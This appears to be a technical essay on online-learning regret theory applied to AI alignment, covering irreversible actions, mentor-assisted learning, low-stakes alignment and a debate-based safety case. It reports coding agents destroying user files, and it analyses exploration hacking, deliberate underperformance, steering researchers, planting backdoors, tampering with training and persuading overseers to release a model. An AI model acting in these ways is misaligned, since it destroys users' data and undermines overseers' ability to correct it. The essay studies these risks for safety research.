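User behavior can drift because the population changes for reasons outside the assistant or because users adapt to the assistant. A developer can separate these causes by keeping one version unchanged for a year. If people who join in December react differently in their first week from those who joined in January, the population has changed. If reactions change with the time since joining, the assistant probably has a part in it. An oblivious adversary can model the first kind of drift. For the second, the state should include the user's adaptation, and slow adaptation leads to a long mixing time.

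A tool that is itself a model may change too often for the learner to restart after each change. A program that uses suggestions from Cursor's Tab, for example, would have to restart its learning several times a day. Inside a sandbox, the developer can freeze the tool, but the agent then trains on an outdated version.

In the model, a prompt injection, in which a web page or message contains instructions aimed at the agent, is one adversarial step, even though the text stays in the transcript. Its later effects come through the agent's own policy, and the files and tools still respond as before. An agent that fetches pages only at fixed points therefore has a small Λ, while one that browses freely may have Λ close to H. The bound for small Λ still depends on the number of states, so it is vacuous when the states are transcripts, and choosing from a short list of versions is again the realistic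 alternative. An attacker who targets the most popular version makes small test groups misleading, because a version with 1% of users may receive few attacks until it becomes the main one.

Other agents are the hardest case. Among the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that shared a message board, any message could change what its readers did next. An experiment that placed a single aligned agent among 1,199 others would estimate something close to external regret. If all the agents are copies of one model, the relevant comparator is a group consisting only of copies of the aligned model. A developer can run such a group in a sandbox, but the whole group counts as one episode. With ten versions, each run on every task, the experts bound requires 115 tasks, or about 1.4 million agent runs.

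## Irreversible actions and help from a supervisor

The bounds for changing dynamics still rely on the learner getting another chance, either because the process mixes or because the next episode starts afresh. Some actions remove that chance. In July 2025 Gemini CLI, a coding agent from Google, tried to move a user's files into a folder that it had failed to create, and each file overwrote the one before. Later that year a user asked Antigravity, another Google coding tool, to clear a project's cache, and it erased his entire drive. The users reported that much of the data was permanently lost. In an MDP, such an action leads to a state from which no policy can return to the previous one.

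### Heaven or Hell

Plaut and colleagues use a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to show why learning alone can't handle such actions. The learner chooses between two actions in the start state. The right one has a loss of 0 and leads permanently to Heaven, where every loss is 0. The wrong one has a loss of 1 and leads permanently to Hell, where every loss is 1. The right action is action 1 in world A and action 2 in world B, and the worlds are otherwise identical.

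Let p be the probability that the learner starts with action 1. The learner has observed nothing that distinguishes the worlds, so p is the same in both.

- In world A the learner goes to Hell with probability 1 − p, and its expected loss over T steps is (1 − p)T.
- In world B it goes to Hell with probability p, and its expected loss is pT.

In each world the best policy loses nothing, so these losses are also the learner's policy regrets. They add up to T, so in at least one world the regret is at least T/2, an average of at least one half per step however long the process runs. After the first step the learner knows which world it is in, but it can no longer use that knowledge.

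External regret does not capture any of this, because both actions have a loss of 1 in Hell. The learner's external regret is only 1, however long the run. An agent that has deleted a database has similarly low external regret, since no other model could have answered the later queries either.

Caution doesn't help a learner that has no information. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a variant in which the learner earns a reward for as long as it repeats action a, and falls into a trap the first time it takes action b. It could avoid the trap by never taking b, but in a second world the two actions are swapped, and the learner can't tell in advance which world it is in. Kosoy adds that algorithms with sublinear regret in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they have to explore.

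### Three ways to make the problem solvable

Every positive result needs an assumption that rules out Heaven or Hell. Plaut and colleagues sort these assumptions into three kinds. The last column gives a rough counterpart of each for an agent in a live workspace.

| Assumption | Forms it takes | Counterpart in a workspace |
|---|---|---|
| Every error is recoverable | Mixing, resets, communicating MDPs, or regret that takes earlier errors as given | Backups of everything the agent can change |
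| The learner knows beforehand what is safe | A known safety constraint, or a known safe policy combined with resets | A list of forbidden commands |
| The learner can get outside help | A mentor who answers questions | The agent asks before it acts |

Almost all the guarantees for online MDPs so far assume that the learner can recover from its errors through mixing, resets or a way back from every state.

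For any task that a person can do, somebody already knows beforehand what is safe. Kosoy argues that this knowledge is hard to write down as a specification because it is complex and partly intuitive. A list of forbidden commands would probably include the one that erases a drive, but it would be unlikely to include an ordinary command to move files, which did the damage in the Gemini case because a folder was missing.

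A learner that relies on a mentor's knowledge has to recognise when to ask for help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, treat each payoff as the chance of avoiding a catastrophe at that step, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding one altogether. Low average regret is too weak a goal. If every action carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided, average regret is only 0.001, but the chance of getting through 10,000 actions without a catastrophe is about 1 in 22,000. They therefore require total regret to go to zero as T grows, which is possible because the agent knows T and can be more careful the longer it has to run.

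They first show that, in general, an algorithm either keeps asking the mentor for help at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor always avoids one. The agent can safely ask less often only if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the agent can learn.

### Learning from a mentor without resets

Plaut and colleagues extend this approach to MDPs with traps and infinitely many states. At each step the agent may ask the mentor, who shows the action they would take in the current state. The agent never sees a loss. The theorem bounds policy regret against the mentor, who starts from the same state, follows their own path and need not be optimal. The agent must also become self-sufficient, meaning that the number of questions must grow more slowly than T.

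The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The dynamics are fixed, and the agent observes the whole state, which is a point in n-dimensional space.
- If the agent in state s copies what the mentor would do in another state s′, the probability of any event at the next step changes by at most L × the distance between s and s′, compared with the mentor's own action in s. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalisation. The agent doesn't need to know L.
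- The agent can calculate the distance from its current state to the nearest state in which the mentor chose a given action.
- The agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's. The class must have a finite Littlestone dimension d, which is the number of mistakes that the best learner makes against the worst sequence of states. Alternatively, it may have a finite VC dimension, the largest number of states on which the class contains every possible combination of answers. In that case the states must also be "σ-smooth": no region may receive more than 1/σ times the probability that some fixed reference distribution gives it.

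Both dimensions are defined for two actions. With more than two actions, the agent can run one copy of the algorithm per action, each predicting whether the mentor would choose that action.

The proof gets from an ordinary online learner to an agent in an MDP with traps by three reductions.

1. **From constant feedback to occasional questions.** An ordinary online learner predicts the mentor's action and sees the right answer every time. Here the agent asks at random in about k of the T steps, and the learner updates only on those answers. The expected number of wrong predictions is then at most T/k times the number that the learner would make in k steps with full feedback. With Littlestone dimension d, that gives at most dT/k.
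2. **From occasional questions to avoiding catastrophes.** Before acting on a prediction, the agent checks whether the mentor has chosen the same action in a state within distance ε. If so, it acts. If not, the state is unfamiliar, and the agent asks and does what the mentor shows. A wrong prediction can therefore do harm only in a familiar state, where local generalisation limits the added risk to Lε. The total added risk is at most LεdT/k.
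3. **From avoiding catastrophes to low regret.** The proof counts any departure from the next states that the mentor's action would have produced as a possible catastrophe. If the total risk of departure is R, the distribution of the agent's states stays within R of the distribution of the mentor's. This adds at most R to the loss at each step, or TR in all.

The last reduction splits policy regret in the same way as the formula with the bracket. The first part is external regret against the mentor, which is at most the number of wrong predictions. The second is the difference between the mentor's losses in the agent's states and the mentor's losses on their own path. A single early departure from that path can affect every later step, so the second part is small only if R shrinks as T grows, and a sublinear bound on R would not be enough.

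With k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε = T^(−1/(n+1)), both regret and the number of questions are of order

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

The regret bound also contains the factor L(d log T + 1/σ), and the bound on questions grows with the volume of the region the states occupy. Without smoothness, the term 1/σ disappears.

Suppose an agent cleans up storage, and the state is a single number between 0 and 1 that measures how long a folder has gone unused. Let T be 10,000 and let L and d both be 1. Then ε is 0.01 and k is 1,000, and the agent makes at most 10 wrong predictions on average. Each adds at most 0.01 to the risk of departing from the mentor's path, so R is at most 0.1 and the regret is at most 1,010, or about 0.1 per step. The agent asks roughly 1,000 questions at random and at most about 200 more because a state is unfamiliar. With 100 million steps, regret per step and the share of steps with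 a question both fall to about 0.01.

One number doesn't describe a folder very well, though, and each further dimension multiplies the required number of steps by 100. Ignoring constants and logarithms, average regret in n dimensions falls to 0.1 after 10^(2n+2) steps, which is a million steps for n = 2 and 10²² for n = 10. At the 400 million requests a day that Cursor's Tab handles, 10²² steps would take 68 billion years, and at the end the agent would still be asking the mentor in a tenth of all steps. Average regret is also proportional to L, so for n = 10, doubling L multiplies the required steps by 2²², or about four million.

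The rate is so slow because the examples have to cover an n-dimensional space, not because errors can be irreversible. Plaut and colleagues point out that a 2012 bound by Ortner and Ryabko has the same exponent, although it assumes that every error is recoverable. An initial set of recorded decisions could supply many of the examples. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

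The proof assumes nothing about the losses except that they lie between 0 and 1. It should therefore also hold if the losses change arbitrarily from step to step, as long as they don't react to the agent. This generality comes with a weaker comparator, the agent's mentor instead of the best policy in hindsight.

### Results for finitely many states

In Kosoy's earlier result, the agent can become better than its supervisor, called the advisor. At each step the agent either acts or delegates to the advisor and observes the advisor's action. In every state, the advisor must never take an action that lowers the best achievable long-run reward, and must take an optimal action with probability above some ε. An advisor who mostly picks at random among safe actions is good enough, even though an agent that always delegated to such an advisor could have linear regret.

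The agent has a finite list of N hypotheses, each of which describes both the dynamics and the advisor's habits. It works in short intervals:

1. Draw a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, and find the best policy under it.
2. Before each action, check every hypothesis that is still in play. If the advisor would never take this action here under one of them, delegate. Otherwise act.
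3. Update the probabilities after each step, and discard hypotheses that have become very unlikely.

The agent thus infers from the advisor's habits which actions are safe. Regret is of order T^(3/4), where T is the effective length of the run, and the number of delegations is of order T^(1/4), which is about 32 for a million steps. But the regret bound also contains the factor N^(3/2). With ten hypotheses, ten actions, an advisor who is right a tenth of the time and recoverable mistakes that lose about nine steps' reward, the bound on average regret falls to 0.1 after about 4.6 trillion steps, ignoring the constant. The agent would probably delegate fewer than ten million of those steps.

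Maillard, Mann and colleagues (2019), in *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, study another kind of help, in which the learner specifies a policy and receives sample runs of it, called rollouts. In a large class of MDPs with traps, their algorithm has what they call active regret of order √T and requests only about log T transitions. According to Plaut, Zhu and Russell, both quantities grow linearly in T in the worst case, because they depend on a parameter that roughly measures how bad an irreversible action can be.

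A sandboxed copy of a workspace can supply such rollouts, so an agent could try a deletion there first, but it can't test an email this way because the sandbox has no copy of the colleague who will read it. Plaut and colleagues' main reservation about both papers is the finite state space, in which an agent with enough time can ask about every state. Transcripts and workspaces practically never repeat, so an agent has to judge how similar a new state is to earlier ones.

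### Doing nothing instead of asking

Because a person can't supervise every deployed system, Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that has no mentor but can always do nothing. In each round, the agent receives an input, a point in n-dimensional space, and either abstains or acts. Abstaining gives a reward of 0, while acting gives a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The agent has a policy that works well for the most familiar input, at the origin, and the reward for acting changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs.

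Two theorems show the limits of this setting:

- If the average distance of the inputs from the origin is infinite, an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. The reward may be 1 − L × distance, so a single careless action is enough.
- If every input lies at distance T, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret. Acting may always bring 1, or it may cost LT − 1 the first time, and only acting would show which. An agent that always abstains avoids the disaster but may give up a reward of 1 in every round.

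The algorithm for the cases in between abstains whenever the input is farther than about ln T from the origin. Within that distance, it divides the space into small cubes and acts in each cube until it has enough evidence that acting there does harm on average. For a million rounds, this distance is about 13.8, so the agent accepts single losses of up to about 14L to learn, but avoids larger ones.

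Regret is of order T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1), plus the expected number of inputs beyond the limit. In ten dimensions (n = 10), the power of T alone would bring average regret down to 0.1 after 10¹² rounds, but the logarithmic factor raises the number of rounds needed to about 10⁴⁰⁴.

| Source | Help | Situation | Regret | Requests for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Advisor acts for the agent | Finite states and hypotheses | T^(3/4) | T^(1/4) |
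| Maillard and colleagues | Rollouts of a chosen policy | Finite states | √T | log T |
| Plaut and colleagues | Mentor shows an action | States in n dimensions | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |
| Liaw and Plaut | None, but the agent may abstain | Independent inputs in n dimensions | T^((n+1)/(n+2)) | None |

In Liaw and Plaut's model, inputs are independent draws from one distribution, so the agent's actions don't affect its later inputs. The model therefore allows large losses but has no trap states. It also assumes that abstaining is harmless. That is true for an agent that hasn't started a task, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it in a worse condition than if it had finished or never started.

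### Whether the supervisor knows the right action

The agent asks for help in states unlike any it has seen, and these may be just as new to the supervisor. If the agent is also faster and more capable than the supervisor, the supervisor's answers will be worst in the states where they matter most. These bad answers don't count as failures in the theorem of Plaut and colleagues, because regret is measured against what the supervisor would have done. An agent that deletes the only backup has zero regret if the supervisor would have deleted it too.

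Learning from a bad expert can be worse than learning without one. In simulations reported in *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025), a learner first studied an expert's data. The data brought no improvement in the worst case when the expert chose at random among the wrong actions, and could raise the learner's regret above that of an uninformed learner when the expert misled it on purpose.

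One reply is to ask less of the supervisor. Kosoy's advisor only has to avoid traps and occasionally take the best action, which is much easier than knowing the best action every time. But the agent treats an action as safe if it is sure that the advisor would sometimes take it. If the advisor had one careless habit, such as occasionally running a clean-up script without reading it, the agent would learn to treat the script as safe.

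*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) proposes a method that requires even less. Several weak overseers score each proposed action and a cautious baseline, such as doing nothing, and the method penalizes the agent for the difference. The weight of the penalty rises after every violation and falls a little after every safe step. On a modified set of coding tasks, weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent that was deliberately misaligned. The guarantee covers only the long-run rate of violations, so a target of 1% permits about 100 violations in 10,000 actions. Because the weight rises only after a violation, the method suits harms that a developer can tolerate more than once.

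A better reply, at least for workspaces, is that many irreversible actions are easy to judge. If Antigravity had asked for permission to erase the whole drive, anyone would have refused, even a worse programmer than the agent. How much the objection matters therefore depends on how many dangerous actions an ordinary reviewer can recognise. Reviewers can usually see the danger in erasing data or sending money, but a harmful change to a medical treatment or to the design of a security system may look fine to everyone until the damage is done.

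Even when the supervisor knows the answer, the agent has to ask the right question. Antigravity would presumably have asked whether it could clear the cache, which the user had already told it to do. Gemini CLI acted as if the folder existed, so its situation would have looked familiar. The theorem excludes such mistakes by assuming that the agent observes the whole state and calculates distances perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare the assumption about distances to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. Developers can rely less on the agent's judgement by putting the check outside the agent, for example in a file system that keeps deleted files for a month. The error is then recoverable, so the agent no longer needs a mentor for it.

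The theorem also assumes that the mentor's policy never changes. In the storage example, the agent asks about 1,200 questions in 10,000 steps. If nearly every answer is yes, the supervisor may start approving requests without reading them. The supervisor's attention then becomes part of the state and depends on how often the agent has asked, as with the user who stops checking an agreeable assistant. Asking only about unfamiliar states would burden the supervisor less, but the agent learns what the mentor would do from the 1,000 random questions.

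## Low-stakes alignment read as a claim about an online MDP

In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked what continued training can guarantee when no small number of decisions does much damage. This excludes cases such as an agent erasing a drive, which further training cannot restore. He argued that in low-stakes settings, a developer with a good training objective can ignore distribution shift, the difference between the inputs a model trained on and those it receives later. The model may perform badly for a while after its inputs change, but the developer keeps training it on the new ones, and the damage in the meantime is small.

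Christiano's formal version, on which *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* builds, has three quantities:

- Uₜ(y) is the expected total utility if the model outputs y at step t and behaves like an aligned model at every later step.
- ρ is the most that one output can matter, meaning the largest possible difference between Uₜ(y) and Uₜ(y′).
- k is the latency. The developer can train the model on all data up to step t before it acts at step t + k.

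The goal is a total utility over T steps that falls short of an aligned model's by at most a constant times ρk√T, where ρk is the damage the model can do between updates. Christiano claims that a developer who could calculate U exactly would reach this goal by ordinary online training, with U as the training signal.

### Replacing one answer at a time

The proof uses a series of hypothetical runs that differ in when an aligned model takes over. In the example of the assistant that remembers its user, suppose the aligned model is always candid and the deployed model is always agreeable. Each run has three answers, and the user starts by checking claims.

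| Answers from the agreeable model | Answers from the candid model | Expected total loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | All three | 0.84 |
| First | Second and third | 1.02 |
| First and second | Third | 1.12 |
| All three | None | 1.02 |

The agreeable model's policy regret is the last loss minus the first, or 0.18. It also equals the sum of the changes from row to row, 0.18 + 0.10 − 0.10. Each change comes from replacing a single answer, with the same history before it and the same candid model after it, so it is a difference between two values of U. Let yₜ be the deployed model's output, and y*ₜ the output that the aligned model would give in the same state. Then, with every term an expected value,

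aligned total utility − actual total utility = Σ [Uₜ(y*ₜ) − Uₜ(yₜ)].

This is the performance-difference lemma with the two policies exchanged. The proof for MDP-E averages the learner's Q-values over the comparator's states, while Christiano's sum averages the comparator's Q-values over the learner's states. Utility is minus the loss, so U equals the negative of the aligned policy's Q-value, plus terms that don't depend on the output. In the example, the candid policy's Q-value is 0.233 higher for an agreeable answer than for a candid one in both user states. Over 1,000 agreeable answers, this adds up to 233, the policy regret found earlier.

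In Christiano's version, only the states that the deployed model reaches count, so the developer can train on real conversations. No one has to work out which state the aligned model would have reached by now, because U already includes the later effects. External regret with U as the loss equals policy regret.

The sum holds even if the dynamics change, attackers react, and the process doesn't mix, because U refers to whatever would happen next. The impossible cases remain, though. If a wrong first choice causes a loss of 1 at every later step, ρ is about T and the bound ρk√T is vacuous.

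When ρ is small, U is very informative. Suppose Hedge chooses between the two styles and receives U for both after each answer. Its policy regret against the always-candid policy over 10,000 answers is at most 0.233 × √(10,000 × ln 2 / 2), or about 14. Neu and colleagues' bound for MDP-E was 3,480, but that bound holds against every policy, so the learner doesn't need to know beforehand which policy is good.

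### Recovery from one bad step

Mixing keeps ρ small, at most τ + 2. The losses of the two outputs differ by at most 1, and the later losses differ by at most τ + 1 in total, as they do after a switch between versions. This bound uses the mixing condition only for the aligned policy.

Low stakes is therefore a weaker condition than uniform mixing, and some deployments that don't mix may still satisfy it. For example, suppose an aligned assistant reviews its stored notes every hundred answers, and a bad note adds 0.2 to the loss on each answer until the next review. If the note has no other lasting effect, it adds at most 20 to the total loss. Similarly, an aligned agent would repair a broken build, so the loss from breaking the build is the loss incurred in repairing it.

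The bound ρ has to hold in every state the deployed model can reach, not only in the usual ones. Deleting one of two copies of a database does almost no harm, because an aligned agent would make another copy. Deleting the second copy destroys the database, and a flawed model can delete both between two updates.

Imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert, has the same structure. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from the problem that a copy trained only on the expert's states has never seen the consequences of its own mistakes. If it errs in a share ε of the expert's states, its total extra loss over T steps can be as high as T²ε. Their algorithm, DAgger, works in rounds:

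1. Let the current copy act.
2. Ask the expert for the right action in each state that the copy reached.
3. Add these examples to all earlier ones and retrain.

If the resulting policy errs in a fraction ε of the states it visits, its total loss exceeds the expert's by at most uTε. The constant u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, so it plays the same role as ρ. For a task of 1,000 steps with an error rate of 0.1%, T²ε is 1,000, the full range of the loss, while with u = 5, uTε is 5. The proof uses the same series of runs, with the expert taking over one step later each time.

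In the worst case, u grows in proportion to T and DAgger has no advantage. Ross and colleagues note that u stays bounded if the expert soon returns to where it would have been anyway, for instance because the process mixes quickly under the expert's policy.

### What the training signal has to contain

The guarantee depends on training with U, but people who rate answers usually see only the answer. In the candid/agreeable example, Hedge learned to flatter from the immediate losses. The guarantee fails there even though the stakes are low, since ρ is only 0.233 and the learner updates after every answer.

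The agreeable answer lowers the immediate loss by 0.1 but causes 0.333 of later loss on average, so a rater has to count about 30% of that later loss to prefer the candid answer. This is easy in the example, because 0.2 of the 0.333 falls on the next answer. If the same loss were spread out with a half-life of 300 answers, the rater would have to foresee about 155 answers, which is two weeks for someone who sends ten messages a day.

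Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, measure something very close to U. Their algorithm, AggreVaTe, interrupts the learner at a random step, tries an action, and lets the expert finish the run. The loss from that point on is a sample of the expert's Q-value for the action. Their motivating example is driving near a cliff. DAgger counts all errors equally, so a learner could imitate the expert very well by driving off the cliff at once, because the expert would go straight from then on.

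For a deployed model, each such sample requires someone to take over from the model and behave well until the consequences are over. A skilled person could do this in a copy of a sandbox, but doing it with a real user would take weeks.

U can also be misleading when the expert is better than the learner can ever become. In another example from Ross and Bagnell, a short road runs between cliffs and a long road is safe. The expert drives the short road safely, so the expert's Q-values favour it, but a learner that can't drive as precisely eventually falls off. Similarly, an agent might begin a risky database migration because U is computed as if a flawless successor will finish it. Christiano avoids the most serious form of this problem by comparing the deployed model with an aligned model of similar ability.

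Christiano doesn't expect anyone to calculate U exactly, since the best decision may depend on facts we get no feedback about for years. He only asks for performance as good as the aligned model's in expectation, given what one can reasonably believe at the time. He also warns that low-stakes situations can still be unsafe, because things can get worse through thousands of small changes that people don't understand, and raters would approve each one.

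### Convexity and the comparator

Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, has regret of order √T if the losses are convex. The expected U is linear in the probabilities of the possible outputs, so the losses would be convex for a model that stored a separate probability for each output in each state, but they aren't convex in the weights of a neural network. Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk about the plans of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, says that proofs for convex losses usually don't cover today's models.

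Christiano replies that a failure to find the best weights hurts aligned and unaligned models alike, so the comparison should be with the best model that training can find. He adds that any satisfactory alignment method already needs an explanation of why an aligned model isn't much harder to find than an unaligned one. This is a reasonable heuristic, but it replaces the theorem's main step with an assumption about training.

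A developer who chooses from a short list of versions doesn't need convexity. With a thousand versions, a ρ of 20 and immediate feedback, Hedge brings the average gap to 0.1 after about 138,000 decisions. The developer can run every version on the actual transcript, but has to know U for all thousand replies at each decision. One of the versions also has to be the aligned model that U refers to.

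The theorems also assume a fixed comparator, whereas Christiano's aligned model improves along with the deployed one. He expects similar methods to work for a comparator that changes with the model, and would also accept a comparison with the most capable aligned model at the end of training. If the comparator changes every week and the learner restarts each time, as it does after a tool update, the regret bound for a year is about 7 times as large.

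A comparator tied to the deployed model's ability has another weakness. If a model deliberately learns less than it could, the aligned model of equal ability it is compared with is weaker too, so the measured gap stays small.

### Latency

Suppose ρ is 20, as for the bad note, and the developer retrains after every million decisions, so k = 10⁶. Ignoring constants, the bound ρk√T allows an average gap of more than 0.1 until T reaches 4 × 10¹⁶. Cursor's Tab would take about 270,000 years to make that many decisions.

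With a fixed delay of k steps, a developer can get a better rate by running k learners in turn, so that each has the feedback from its last decision before it makes the next. Each learner makes T/k decisions with regret of order √(T/k), so their total regret is of order √(kT). Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2026), in *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization*, trace this argument to Weinberger and Ordentlich (2002). *Online Learning* gets the same rate with a single learner. An earlier step of its analysis has a term proportional to k², which leads to k√T, and a sharper estimate replaces k² with k.

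With ρ√(kT), the average gap falls to 0.1 after 4 × 10¹⁰ decisions, or 100 days of Tab's traffic. This requires (ρ/0.1)², or 40,000, updates for any k. Tab makes a million decisions, the number per update here, in less than four minutes. A product that retrains once a day would need 110 years to make that many updates.

No learner can avoid this in the worst case, because an adversary can repeat the same problem k times before the first feedback arrives. *Parallel Online Learning* (2011) points out that knowing about the repetition in advance doesn't help the learner. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) reports that a delay multiplies regret in adversarial problems but only adds to it in stochastic ones, where inputs come from a stable distribution. If the added regret is about ρk, 200 updates are enough. *Slow Learners are Fast* (2009) also gives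 an additive bound, of order k² log T + √T, but its first term is too large to help when k is a million.

Delays in deployment are also uneven, since a failed test is visible within seconds and a misled user perhaps after months. Ryabchenko and colleagues show that, for convex losses with bounded gradients, only the total delay matters, and a learner can ignore the slowest feedback by accepting one unit of regret per ignored decision. With a ρ of 20, ignoring 1% of decisions can add 0.2 to the average gap, so this works only if fewer than 1% of decisions have very late consequences. Kulkarni and colleagues list a lower bound of order H√D for episodes of H steps with total delay D, so resets don't eliminate the regret caused by delay.

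Low latency also conflicts with training on observed consequences. If the developer waits to observe the consequences of an answer, k includes the waiting time. With a one-month wait in each cycle, 40,000 cycles would take about 3,300 years. A developer who predicts the consequences can retrain within minutes, but then depends on the predictions being accurate.

### An assumption about the environment

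Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, initially saw the low-stakes assumption as a way to set aside distribution shift. He thought other assumptions would isolate the problem just as cleanly, such as assuming that the AI system is trying to optimise the true reward function. Christiano objected that this assumption has no clear meaning if there are several reasonable ways to extend a reward function from the training examples to new situations. He was also wary of assuming optimal behaviour, because this would make methods that no real training could carry out look good.

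Shah pointed out that low stakes also assumes away a lot, including an AI that tampers with its own training. Christiano answered that the assumption is about the problem a developer faces. He said that some real problems do have low stakes, but that a developer can't use the assumption to excuse an algorithm that creates high stakes of its own. Shah then changed his mind and considered low stakes the cleaner assumption, because it is about the environment, which is given, and not about the AI system, which the developer still has to build.

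The formal version mostly supports Christiano, since the dynamics and the losses determine ρ once the aligned policy is fixed. But ρ also depends on which aligned policy is chosen. If a skilled aligned agent repairs a broken repository in five steps and a mediocre one needs fifty, the same mistake has a ρ ten times as large when the mediocre agent's policy is used. The latency k depends on the developer's set-up, as Christiano partly concedes when he says that U depends on the training procedure.

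One reader later concluded that existing techniques have practically solved the low-stakes problem, and that the remaining danger is an AI that causes abrupt and irreversible change. The experiment by Kirk and colleagues is evidence against the first claim. Their models became more sycophantic when trained on people's ratings, in ordinary conversations where no single reply could do much harm.

### The debate safety case

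A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular deployment. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* concerns an AI model that does AI research inside a company. In training, two copies of the model debate whether an answer is right, and a simulated human judge decides who wins. One copy breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The safety case has four main claims:

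1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play.
2. When both play that well, the system makes mistakes in at most a share ε′ of cases.
3. Online training keeps the error rate during deployment below a slightly higher level, ε.
4. With an error rate of ε, the system can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

In terms of the online MDP, the first claim replaces convexity, the second concerns the training signal, the third is the regret bound and the fourth limits ρ. A footnote in the sketch gives the combined bound as a constant times ρk√T + ρε′T. The second term has the same form as DAgger's uTε. The judge only has to assess whether an output is correct, not estimate U, and the sketch assumes that each remaining error does the worst possible harm. More training doesn't shrink the second term. With a ρ of 20, it adds 0.2 per decision if ε′ is 1% and 0.02 if ε′ is 0.1%.

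A model can do harm without producing any incorrect output. Pfau worries about a model whose answers all look good and are individually reasonable, but that systematically steers researchers away from a promising direction or prepares a code base for later backdoors. Each such answer has a slightly worse U than the aligned one but passes as correct.

#### Drift and bad actions

The section on drift relies entirely on online training. The developer runs a debate on every answer and action and retrains the model every k steps. The sketch also requires evidence that the updates are frequent enough and reach all copies of the model.

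However, a regret bound limits the average error over the whole deployment, and the fourth claim needs a limit for each run. In the sketch, Z is the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome. Suppose a run has 10,000 actions and ε is 1%. The expected number of bad actions is then 100, so a Z of 1,000 seems safe. But over 100 runs, an average of 1% allows 10,000 bad actions, and they could all fall in one run. Frequent updates make this less likely, but if the inputs change suddenly, all k actions before the next update may be bad. Z should therefore be well above k as well as above 100.

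Z can also fall during deployment. According to the sketch, online training may make the model more capable, so that it needs fewer actions to do harm. If runs can coordinate, bad actions add up across them, and copies of the same model might coordinate even without exchanging messages.

#### What leaves the datacentre

The research agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, and it runs for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, doing one to two weeks of human work. It returns something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre. A second copy, which can't run code, answers the researchers' questions in conversation. The developers need a separate argument that this copy is safe.

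The reset erases files but not the paper. Researchers read it, change their plans and choose their next question based on it, so the research programme as a whole doesn't start afresh. A false paper may misdirect months of work, so its ρ is much larger than that of a command inside the datacentre. The developers therefore use a paper only if it passes n further debates. If a false paper passed each debate independently with probability 10%, it would pass five with probability 1 in 100,000. But five debates are hardly better than one if the paper passes because of a bias that all the judges share.

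The updated weights also have to survive the reset, or the training would be lost. The episodic theorems allow one run to influence later runs in this way, provided the weights change only through the intended updates. If an agent interfered with its own training in the datacentre, the weights would become another channel between runs.

#### Criticism and high stakes

Much of the difficulty lies in the first claim, because a model may avoid trying a strategy that training would reward, which keeps training from reinforcing it. This is called exploration hacking. Bandit algorithms keep trying every option by design, and their guarantees depend on this, whereas a capable model partly controls what it tries. According to the sketch, its argument requires evidence that the model isn't missing out on much reward, and nobody knows how to get that evidence.

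When UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, posted the sketch on a forum, one commenter argued that solving exploration hacking in general would require solving most of the alignment problem. A general solution would have to make a model reveal anything it knows that people can verify, even a password. Random exploration wouldn't find a password of twelve letters and digits, because there are about 3 × 10²¹ possible ones.

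Another commenter doubted that human judges, real or simulated, would stay reliable on questions unlike any they had considered before. Online training adapts the model to new questions but does not by itself improve the judges. One answer in the discussion was to limit the system to questions where human judgement is known to work, which is safer but leaves some of the model's knowledge unused.

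A third objection was that the debaters, perhaps together with the simulated judge, would persuade people to let them out. One of the researchers behind the sketch agreed that the fourth claim was its weakest part, especially the assumption that the set-up would hold, but expected that other safeguards could handle this for a time. OpenAI agents that were also supposed to be isolated shared a message board.

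The third and fourth claims both fail when stakes are high, since a few errors are enough for disaster and retraining comes too late. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* suggests debating candidate actions before the model carries any of them out. The model could propose many actions, and the system would carry out only one that survives the debate. The model's errors would do no harm as long as the debate caught them, so the developer could keep training on them. But the guarantee would depend on the debate catching every catastrophic action the first time it came up.
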